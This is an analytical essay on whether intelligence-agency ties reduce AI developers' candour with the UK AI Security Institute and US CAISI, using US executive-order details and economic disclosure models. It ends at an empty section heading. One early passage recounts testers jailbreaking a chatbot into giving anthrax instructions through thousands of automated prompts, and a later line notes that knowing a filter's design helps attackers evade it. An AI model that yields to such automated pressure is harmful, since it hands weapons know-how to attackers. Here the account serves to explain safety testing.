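# Do intelligence ties make AI developers less candid with government AI institutes?

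## What developers show the institutes, and how intelligence agencies are connected

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release. They look for capabilities that affect public safety and national security, such as helping users carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons, and share their findings with the developer and other parts of government. Neither institute can force a developer to take part, so most of what they learn comes from voluntary disclosure. Both also have close ties to intelligence and security agencies, and the US ties tightened considerably during 2026. A company might hesitate to show a testing body a problem if the information could reach a spy agency or an official with the power to delay its product. It is hard to judge whether companies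 hold back for that reason without knowing what they have to show and who is connected to whom.

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and access to leading models before deployment. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a typical test. Four experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. After a test like this, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

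CAISI is smaller and has been less stable. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its regular allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund.

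AISI has no regulatory power. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to its staff. A developer that refuses either institute's request may lose some goodwill, but the institute itself cannot penalise it.

### What a developer can give or keep back

Candour, in this setting, means how fully and how early a developer shows an institute what it knows, including the bad news. It has several parts, and a company can be generous with one and close-fisted with another:

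- Early access to the model. Testers who get a model a few days before launch can confirm a problem, but they have little chance of changing anything.
- Versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model on public sale refuses many dangerous requests, and the refusals hide what it could do for someone who got past them. Developers "frequently" hand over such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).
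- Internal test results. Developers run their own evaluations during training. An institute that sees only the finished model does not know which tests went badly on the way.
- Logs and reasoning traces, meaning the record of each step an AI agent took and the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example of an agent booking a flight: the booking can look correct at the end, and only the full sequence of steps would reveal that the agent made a serious mistake.
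- Incident reports, which tell the institute what happened when a model did something its developer did not intend, whether in a test or in use.
- Training details: the data, methods and computing power behind the model.

Outsiders would notice the absence of some of these items more easily than others. AISI knows when a company launches a model without letting AISI test it first, but if the company leaves an embarrassing internal result out of the material it shares, probably nobody outside ever finds out. Public evidence about candour therefore mostly concerns access to models, which is the easiest part to observe and perhaps not the part where a nervous company would hold back.

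The public record is unclear even on basic matters, such as what the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows about how models are trained. The New York Times reported in 2026 that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created, while AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These accounts could both be true if companies explain how they build safeguards but withhold training details, though this is a guess. Neither account establishes that AISI asked for those details and was refused. Companies also have obvious commercial reasons to keep them from anyone.

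### The British ties

The most visible British tie is through Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, who used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's intelligence, security and cyber agency. Transformer, which first reported the appointment, dates it to September 2025. AISI also recruits other staff from the intelligence agencies, as well as from universities and technology companies.

The AI Security Institute also has ties to security officials through its external advisory board. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) named two serving officials as members, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. The institute's current description of the board mentions national security leaders but names only the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so it is unclear whether Keast-Butler is still a member. Neither document sets out what board members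 can see or decide, so a seat on the board is not evidence of access to a company's logs.

The working relationships probably matter more to a developer than the board does. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with other national security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats. It also keeps much of its research private and, as The New York Times reported, shares that research only with certain government agencies and companies. The Times did not name the agencies. It is also unclear how much of what developers hand over counts as "research". The term could cover AISI's own finding that a model can carry out a particular cyber attack without covering a developer's confidential account of why its safeguards failed.

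Most of these intelligence ties are old. The head of GCHQ was on AISI's advisory board within about a year of the institute's start, when it had some 30 technical researchers. There is therefore hardly any period before the ties with which to compare British developers' later behaviour.

### The American ties up to May 2026

An early tie in the US is the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of experts from several agencies who focus on AI and national security. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests of a model, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A developer that gives CAISI access to a model may therefore also be giving access to specialists from other agencies, though through tests run by a civilian office.

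On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, these brought the number of developers giving CAISI pre-release access to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST gives no reason for this in its announcement, but a plausible one is that some tests of cyber or weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish. The drawback for the developer is that information in classified work tends to flow only to the government. The developer's own staff may lack the clearances to see what the testers did with the model, or everything they concluded.

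CAISI soon took the announcement down on instructions from White House officials, who were still finishing an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting several other officials.

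The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered one and give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The access period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public launch. The order therefore allows for earlier access than press summaries suggest, since they often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Under another clause, the section can't be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

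The order does not mention CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is just one of the officials the three lead bodies must consult. For a developer used to dealing with CAISI, the order moved an important decision from a civilian measurement office to the head of an intelligence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the Treasury and CISA share in designing the benchmark, but the criticism holds for the final decision.

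The order gives developers some reassurance about their material by making access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. However, it leaves the content of those requirements to the framework, and its closing provisions create no right that anyone could enforce against the government. Developers receive test results only "as appropriate".

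### The unpublished framework

The framework was due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that it was complete but declined to describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (2026), they had apparently not seen the details of the final version before a briefing the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended that briefing, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed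 what outsiders did not know about it.

What is known about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms. The framework reportedly covers models that show state-of-the-art capabilities, present national security risks, and are closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). One person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk. Various administration officials run the review, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Officials also reportedly told companies to submit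 models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (snapshots saved partway through training).

Two of these terms make developers' motives harder to infer. If handing over a model limits a company's own engineers' use of it for up to a month, the company has a reason to delay that is unrelated to intelligence ties. And if officials ask for near-final versions, a company that hands over a model late may be doing what the government asked.

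### What happened to CAISI

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had pushed for security considerations to carry more weight. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI talked to the administration about the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities.

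OpenAI's lobbying is one of the few direct signs of what a developer wants from these arrangements, but the newspaper's sources do not establish the company's motive. OpenAI may trust civilian testers more than security officials. It may just as plausibly have wanted to avoid starting again with a new office after spending years building a relationship with another, or have feared a slower release process.

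CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October Trump made Jay Clayton responsible for coordinating federal AI policy, in addition to his job as Director of National Intelligence, which is to oversee the NSA and the other US intelligence agencies. The same month a White House official told the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A senior Commerce official added that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to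 co-manage CAISI, which would mean White House involvement began in the spring, before the order.

By 8 November, two former officials had told AP that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had still not resumed publishing. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, possibly to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

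The people above CAISI now include officials who can influence whether and when a model goes on sale, and the head of US intelligence now coordinates the policy they work under. The evidence does not show a takeover by the intelligence services, however. Cairncross and Kratsios are White House officials, and neither runs an intelligence agency. No published account describes CAISI as reporting to Clayton.

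### People, findings and control

"Ties" can mean shared people, shared findings or shared control, and each would give a developer a different reason for caution.

Hiring former intelligence staff is the mildest form of connection between an institute and an intelligence agency. A director who once worked at GCHQ brings contacts and habits of mind, and perhaps better security for the secrets that companies share with the institute. A wary developer might suspect that the director talks informally with former colleagues, but having once employed the director gives GCHQ no right to see the institute's information. Britain has the best-documented ties of this kind.

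Shared findings are a more concrete worry, because the institute passes what it has learned to another agency, which may have its own uses for it. An unpatched way round a model's safeguards, which the developer would want to close, could be useful to an agency whose work includes breaking into other people's systems. Britain shares findings in some form with selected agencies, and the US does so through the TRAINS Taskforce and joint evaluations. Neither country has a public list of which findings go to which agencies.

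Shared control means that a security or intelligence official decides something that affects the developer. The clearest example is the NSA director's power to designate covered models. Designation carries no penalty in itself, but it triggers the request for early access, which creates a risk that officials will find something they dislike before launch. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they expected security officials to judge a model risky and slow its release. No comparable power is on record in Britain, where GCHQ is connected to AISI through people and partnerships but has no known say over releases.

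If intelligence ties do make developers less candid, the effect should depend more on how much control intelligence agencies have over an institute than on whether it employs people with intelligence backgrounds. It should therefore be stronger in the US since June 2026 than it has ever been in Britain. This prediction is difficult to test because so much else about American AI policy changed in the same months.

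### Choosing to withhold, and being told to

A developer may withhold something from an institute because it would rather not share it, or because a government has told it not to. Only the first is a failure of candour, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened. Conner lists among the open questions whether the unpublished framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to an American model that its developer would gladly have shared.

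A restricted launch is not evidence that a developer was hiding anything from officials. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it gave access only to a small group of partners, but it had already shown the US government its plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI said the government had asked for the restriction: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, quotes this passage and argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

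Companies seem to be under considerable pressure to join the voluntary framework. A source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), participation is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. This pressure could well increase access to models while reducing candour. A company that submits its model out of fear meets the visible demand, but it can still withhold internal test results, logs and details of awkward incidents.

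## What economic models of disclosure predict

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when someone with private information will reveal it to an audience that acts on it. Most of the work concerns sellers and buyers, or managers and investors, but a developer deciding what to show an institute faces much the same choice. The models help to show what would have to be true for intelligence ties to make developers less candid, and which information they would withhold first, but they can't measure the size of the effect.

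### When silence counts as bad news

Under some conditions, people who are free to keep quiet end up revealing everything, a result economists call "unravelling". Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can print the number on the label, but a lie would be caught because anyone can open the box and count.

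If the seller prints nothing, a buyer can reason that the box is probably empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest number that would make a vague label true, so the seller does best to print the exact number. The argument works even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, the case Grossman chose because the temptation to mislead is strongest there.

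Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* with a more general model, meant to cover regulated firms and their regulators as well as salesmen and customers. In the model, the regulator assumes that any information a firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best by disclosing everything.

The prediction of full disclosure holds only if disclosure is costless, the audience knows that the information exists and can check it, and the discloser cares what the audience concludes. If AI developers met these conditions, an institute would assume that any result it had not seen was terrible, every developer with a better one would hurry to show it, and intelligence ties would hardly matter. Each condition fails to some degree for AI developers, and intelligence ties most directly affect the cost of disclosure.

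### Adding a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled a manager who can release or withhold information about an asset's value. Releasing it carries a fixed cost (competitors may learn something, for example), so the manager releases only news above a certain threshold. Richardson (2001), who extends the model in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that a higher cost raises the threshold. A developer's costs could include staff time and the risks that information leaks, that officials delay a launch, and that an agency exploits a flaw before the developer has fixed it. Intelligence ties could add to the last two risks in particular.

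The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Let a model's safety *v* lie between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer knows *v* and wants the institute to think well of its model. If it discloses, it gets the institute's accurate opinion minus the cost of disclosing, *v* − *c*. If it stays silent, the institute values its model at the average of all the silent developers' models. When every developer below some threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

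*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With no cost, the threshold is zero and every developer discloses, as before. With *c* = 0.1, the developers with the worst 20% of models stay silent, and with *c* = 0.25 the worst half do. The threshold is twice the cost because each better developer that stays silent raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive. With a cost of 0.1, a developer at 0.15 gets 0.05 by disclosing and 0.1, the silent group's average, by staying silent.

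Ties can also give the developer intelligence about who is trying to steal its models, or testing by specialists it could not hire. If ties raise the cost to 0.25 but a developer that discloses also gains 0.15, the net cost is 0.1 and the silent share returns to 20%. If the gain exceeded the cost, every developer would disclose.

Whether ties reduce candour therefore depends on how much they harm developers compared with how much they benefit them, so knowing that ties exist isn't enough to predict even whether candour will rise or fall. When candour falls, the developers with the worst news are the first to stop disclosing. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, 80% of developers would still disclose, and an observer counting disclosures might conclude that the system was healthy, even though the other 20% had the models that the institute most needed to examine.

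Threat intelligence gives a developer a reason to disclose an awkward internal result only if receiving the intelligence depends on that disclosure. A developer that receives it simply for taking part has no extra reason to mention the result.

The threshold also depends on how much the developer values the institute's opinion. If it values that opinion *w* times as much as in the example, the threshold becomes 2*c*/*w*. A company that cares little about a civilian measurement office's opinion may care a great deal once the office's findings reach people who influence releases or government contracts. Control by security officials can therefore raise both the cost of disclosing bad news and the harm from looking evasive. If *c* and *w* both double, the silent share stays the same. The prediction that candour should suffer most where agencies have the most control therefore holds only if control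 raises the cost of disclosure proportionally more than the value of a good reputation.

Assuming a flat cost probably overstates how much developers disclose, because officials are more likely to delay a model with a serious flaw. If the cost in the example rises steadily from 0.1 for a perfect model to 0.2 for the worst possible one, the share that stays silent grows from 20% to about 33%.

The cost of disclosure can also change over time. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Zhu points out that the threshold falls when the cost does, which could explain why companies with bad results tend to report them late. A developer's costs plausibly fall once it has launched a model or patched a flaw. If they drop from 0.25 to 0.1, the developers between 0.2 and 0.5 then disclose, but perhaps too late for the institute to influence the launch. HKU Business School's *Timely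 Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes a related argument from critics of fast reporting rules for security breaches, who say that early disclosure can expose a weakness before the company has dealt with it, giving the company a reason to shade the details and buy time. That reason is stronger if the recipient works with an agency that might want to use the weakness.

In later work by Verrecchia, which Richardson also summarises, more precise information lowers the disclosure threshold because withholding it harms the company more. A developer would therefore find it harder to withhold a clear, repeatable test result than an ambiguous sign of trouble in a log, but early warnings are often ambiguous.

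### When the institute does not know whether a finding exists

Buyers of apples know that the seller has counted them, but an institute often doesn't know whether a developer has run a particular test or whether anything went wrong during training. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that this kind of doubt stops the unravelling even when disclosure costs nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing after a bad one, and the buyer can't tell this silence from that of a seller whose test was inconclusive.

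The effect can be large. On the same scale from 0 to 1, with free disclosure and a 75% chance that the developer has a result, developers with the worst third of results hide them in equilibrium. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their models average 0.5, while the other half are hiding results that average about 0.17. The institute therefore values the silent group at 1/3, so even a developer with a result just below 1/3 gains by staying silent.

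Doubt and cost can also occur together. For the same invented example, the table shows what share of the developers that have a result hide it.

| Cost of disclosure | Institute knows there is a result | Institute thinks a result 75% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 63% |

When the institute is unsure, developers hide a good deal even if disclosure costs nothing. Raising the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.25 then increases hiding by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 when the institute is sure. On these numbers, much of the hiding would happen without any intelligence ties, so evidence that developers withhold internal results would not be enough to show that ties to GCHQ or the NSA are the cause.

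This model fits internal test results and incidents much better than it fits access to models, because outsiders can notice a missing model but not a missing test result. For the same reason, they can't easily tell whether a company reported a problem late because it withheld the news or because it found the problem late. BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research in which 90% of smaller data breaches came to light within a year, while larger ones took up to 18 months to reach similar levels. Companies could have been withholding their worst news, but the article suggests that skilled attackers may have hidden the larger breaches better.

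Milgrom acknowledged that his full-disclosure result assumes the audience can verify both each piece of data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer can hand over a test result for checking, but has no comparable way to prove that there are no others.

He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. If a seller has ten findings and the buyer has time for three, the seller reports the three most favourable. An institute with a small staff and a few weeks of access is in a similar position, at least if the developer chooses where it looks. More testers, including specialists on loan from security agencies, would leave the developer less room to choose. This way, closer ties could improve what the institute learns even if they don't make the developer more willing to help.

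### Claims that nobody can check

Some statements are too vague or too costly to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. If sellers can make only claims of this kind and have no other way to prove their quality, buyers pay them all the same price, and good sellers earn less than they would if buyers could identify them.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk" covers messages that a speaker can send without expense or penalty and that nobody can check. How much the speaker can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. If they roughly align, the speaker can convey something coarse but useful, such as that a problem is serious, but not exactly how serious. If the speaker wants to look as good as possible whatever the truth, the messages convey nothing, because every developer would use any phrase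 that impressed the institute and the phrase would soon become uninformative.

The interests of developers and institutes partly overlap. Both want to stop criminals using a model to attack hospitals, and a developer may value a warning about a problem its own staff missed. Their interests diverge when the warning could delay a profitable launch. Intelligence ties could widen this gap by involving an agency that may want a flaw left open. A developer that wants the flaw fixed would then have little reason to discuss it frankly.

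How much a developer has to rely on unverified claims depends on what it hands over. An institute that has the model can repeat a test of whether the model will help with a cyber attack. It can check much less when a company describes how it trained the model, or says that it investigated an incident thoroughly and found nothing else. Specialists from an intelligence agency may be able to check technical claims that a civilian office would have to take on trust, which would move developers back towards the apple seller's position.

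### Penalties, audits and breach reports

Lawmakers can also change the incentives by penalising silence. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse schemes that reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations, as some environmental and safety regulation does. Suppose the authorities catch 20% of violators and fine them £10 million, so the expected fine is £2 million. If the law charges people who come forward slightly less than £2 million, a violator who cares only about the expected cost will report. The expected penalty for a violation is almost unchanged, the authorities save the cost of finding those who confess, and those who confess pay a fixed sum instead of risking a £10 million fine.

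Neither AISI nor CAISI can run such a scheme, since neither can fine a developer or promise it leniency from others. Ties to more powerful officials could even discourage reporting, if a developer that reported a flaw faced a certain delay instead of a possible one. Suppose officials would delay a launch by one month if the developer reported a flaw, and by three months if it hid the flaw and they discovered it. A developer that wanted to minimise expected delay would report the flaw only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three.

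A model by Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, is closer to the institutes' work, because the authority that receives the reports also uses them to help other firms protect themselves. A firm that suffers a security breach may or may not detect it. If it does, it decides whether to report, and reporting costs it *q* (paperwork, and perhaps damage to its reputation if the authority publishes). A firm that stays silent risks an audit, which happens with probability *a* and always uncovers the breach. It then pays *q* anyway, plus a penalty *S*. Reporting is worthwhile only if *q* is no more than *a*(*q* + *S*), so the lowest audit probability that works is

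*a* = *q*/(*q* + *S*).

If the penalty equals the cost of reporting, the authority has to audit half of all firms to get them to report. If the penalty is ten times the cost, auditing about 9% is enough. Without audits, firms won't report if reporting costs them anything, however large the penalty.

This model predicts far less disclosure than the threshold model, in which a small disclosure cost keeps only a few firms silent. Here, firms gain nothing from the authority's good opinion, and the authority infers nothing from their silence. Those assumptions seem about right for an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Firms also have little to gain from reporting, since the authority's advice mainly protects other firms. AI developers may face the same problem when a method for getting round one company's safeguards also works on its rivals' models.

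Laube and Böhme doubted that regulators could audit on the necessary scale. Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so auditing half would have meant 40,000 audits. That objection mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, where five companies supply CAISI with models before release. The obstacle is that neither institute has the legal authority to demand a developer's internal records. An intelligence agency might still make discovery more likely if it learned of incidents from its own sources. In the formula, ties would then raise both the cost of reporting, which discourages disclosure, and the chance of discovery, which encourages it.

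Another of their objections does apply here. Auditors can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it, so heavy penalties also punish firms that didn't know. In the model from a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), the reporting duty leads firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Under a voluntary system, developers may instead test too little, because a developer that expects trouble from a bad result and no penalty for skipping the test can decide not to run it.

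There is some evidence that even legal duties to disclose do not stop companies from hoarding bad news. *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) uses the fact that US states introduced these laws at different times. After a state introduced one, companies' share prices were at greater risk of crashing, which suggests that managers had been holding back bad news that later came out all at once. This evidence is indirect, and the managers were worried about investors, who can sell their shares in minutes. AI developers should have less of this fear when dealing with an institute that keeps what they tell it confidential.

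### Repeated dealings and few developers

The apple seller meets each buyer once, but the same handful of companies submit model after model to AISI and CAISI, which should generally favour candour. If an institute discovers that a developer hid something, it can distrust that developer's next submission, and a developer with a good record may get a more sympathetic hearing when something goes wrong. But repeated dealings can also discourage disclosure, because a company that volunteers an alarming result this year may find that security officials examine every later model more closely.

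The small number of developers also weakens the institute's bargaining position. Unravelling requires an audience that is suspicious and can act on its suspicions. A buyer who suspects the worst of an unlabelled product can refuse to buy it. An institute that depends on goodwill has no comparable response, and it might lose access altogether if it openly treated every gap in a developer's material as a sign of guilt. With so few companies, the institute would also find it hard to pass on a finding without revealing whose model it concerns, even with the name removed, so onward sharing is riskier for a developer than it would be for one of 80,000 German firms.

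Institutes with intelligence partners may also have other sources of information about the developers they test. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that an extra source can reduce disclosure. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects informative evidence to move the other towards his own view. A developer confident in its model may therefore expect an agency's information to persuade the institute anyway, and so have less reason to bear the cost of disclosure. Under some conditions the institute ends up worse informed than it would have been without the extra source. When hiding information is what costs money, outside information encourages disclosure instead. If developers did become less forthcoming as intelligence ties tightened, it might be because they expected the agencies to inform the institute,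 not because they feared the agencies.

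## Commercial secrets: what contracts and laws protect

A developer that shares a secret with an institute risks it reaching people the developer did not intend. How serious that risk is depends on the secret, who ends up with it, and what the institute and its partner agencies may legally do with it. American and British law both protect companies fairly well against publication. They do much less to control the sharing of secrets between parts of government, and intelligence ties make that sharing more likely.

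### The secrets and how they could leak

A model's weights are usually the developer's most valuable secret, because anyone who steals them gets the finished model without paying to train it. An institute can test a model without holding a copy by sending prompts to the developer's servers. But testing in a classified environment may require a copy on government computers, and the developer then relies on the government's security as well as its own.

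Training methods are valuable mainly to rivals, who could save months by learning what worked. Safeguard designs are also valuable to attackers, because anyone who knows how a filter recognises dangerous requests can more easily word one that it misses. Details of unreleased capabilities and launch dates lose most of their value once the product is out, but before then a rival can learn from them what it has to match and by when. A developer that gives officials 30 days with a model under Executive Order 14409 also tells them roughly when it plans to release the model.

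Any of these secrets could reach a rival through a break-in at a government office or a careless official. They could also reach one through the "trusted partners" who get early access under the order, because some of them may compete with the developer. Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing these partners. Competitors can also request government records under freedom-of-information laws.

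People carry secrets with them when they change jobs. The institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test, and some of their staff will later work in industry. A tester who has read five companies' results and then joins a sixth company will still know which approaches failed, and that knowledge can affect their work there even if they break no rules.

The commercial risk most closely connected with intelligence ties is that defence and intelligence agencies also buy AI systems. An official who has seen a model's weak points has an advantage when negotiating a contract or choosing between suppliers. A company in dispute with one of these agencies has more to fear. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that giving the government a say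 over trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic's lawsuit over the label was unresolved when the order came out in June 2026. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, is part of the Defense Department. The article doesn't suggest that officials used test results against Anthropic, but the dispute gives other developers a reason to consider who sees their own results.

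### What companies have said

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed compulsory reports on advanced AI, which gave companies an early chance to put their worries on record. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, wanted quarterly notifications from any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or owned a very large computing cluster. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau would then have asked who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and what it had found in red-team tests, which attack a system to find its flaws. The tests covered whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to qualify.

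The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it, although its draft had companies sending their notifications by email. It promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. That section prohibits disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence.

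Three trade associations replied on 11 October 2024 with similar requests about secrecy. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked the bureau to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, to collect as little as possible, and to find something safer than email. It said these steps would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and wanted the reports kept in an isolated system with strict limits on who could get in and what could leave. It also said that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately is poor protection, because an attacker who gets into the inbox has both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked in a single sentence for the reports to be confidential,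 secure and exempt from information requests.

All three associations wrote more about the workload. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15, and the associations thought this was far too low.

None of them objected to intelligence or military agencies reading the reports, though they had been given reason to think this might happen. The bureau had explained that it wanted the information partly to judge which models the defence industry could use, and it included signals intelligence devices in its examples of that industry's products. Nor did any of them object to giving the information to the office that enforces export controls. SIIA acknowledged that the bureau's export-control expertise was a factor in its getting the job, and asked it to request only records narrowly tailored to "national defense" concerns. That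 would have reduced the amount of material, but defence officials would still have been its obvious readers.

The associations' silence on this point is only weak evidence that developers were unworried. Most of their members do not train frontier models, and an association is unlikely to accuse intelligence agencies of bad faith in a public letter to their government. The reports would also have been compulsory, so the associations were discussing how the government should handle information and had no reason to say what their members would volunteer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule.

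Two months later, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary arrangement to the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan. Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps a reimagined US AI Safety Institute, that would coordinate expertise from across the national security community. They could test models at federal agencies' secure sites and would receive classified intelligence about threats. To encourage them to join, the government would offer easier routes to contracts, including national security work, and "strong protections for any company information shared". Participants would also get relief from some state laws.

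OpenAI was therefore asking for closer ties and better confidentiality together, which fits the idea that benefits from the agencies can offset the cost of disclosure. It did not specify what the protections should cover. Either a ban on publication or a ban on sharing with other agencies would fit the wording, but only the second would address a company's concern about information reaching the NSA. OpenAI was also lobbying a new administration for contracts and legal relief, so it had good reason to sound keen on working with security officials even if it had private reservations.

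In its submission to the same consultation, Google expressed more concern about secrets, but mainly about their reaching the public. According to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*, the company called disclosure rules like those the EU was considering "overly broad". It wanted the US government to oppose rules that required "divulging trade secrets", allowed competitors to copy products, or showed adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Google also recommended that the government work with industry and friendly countries on protocols for finding and addressing national security risks in frontier systems. The two positions are consistent if a company trusts officials to keep what they learn confidential.

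### American protections

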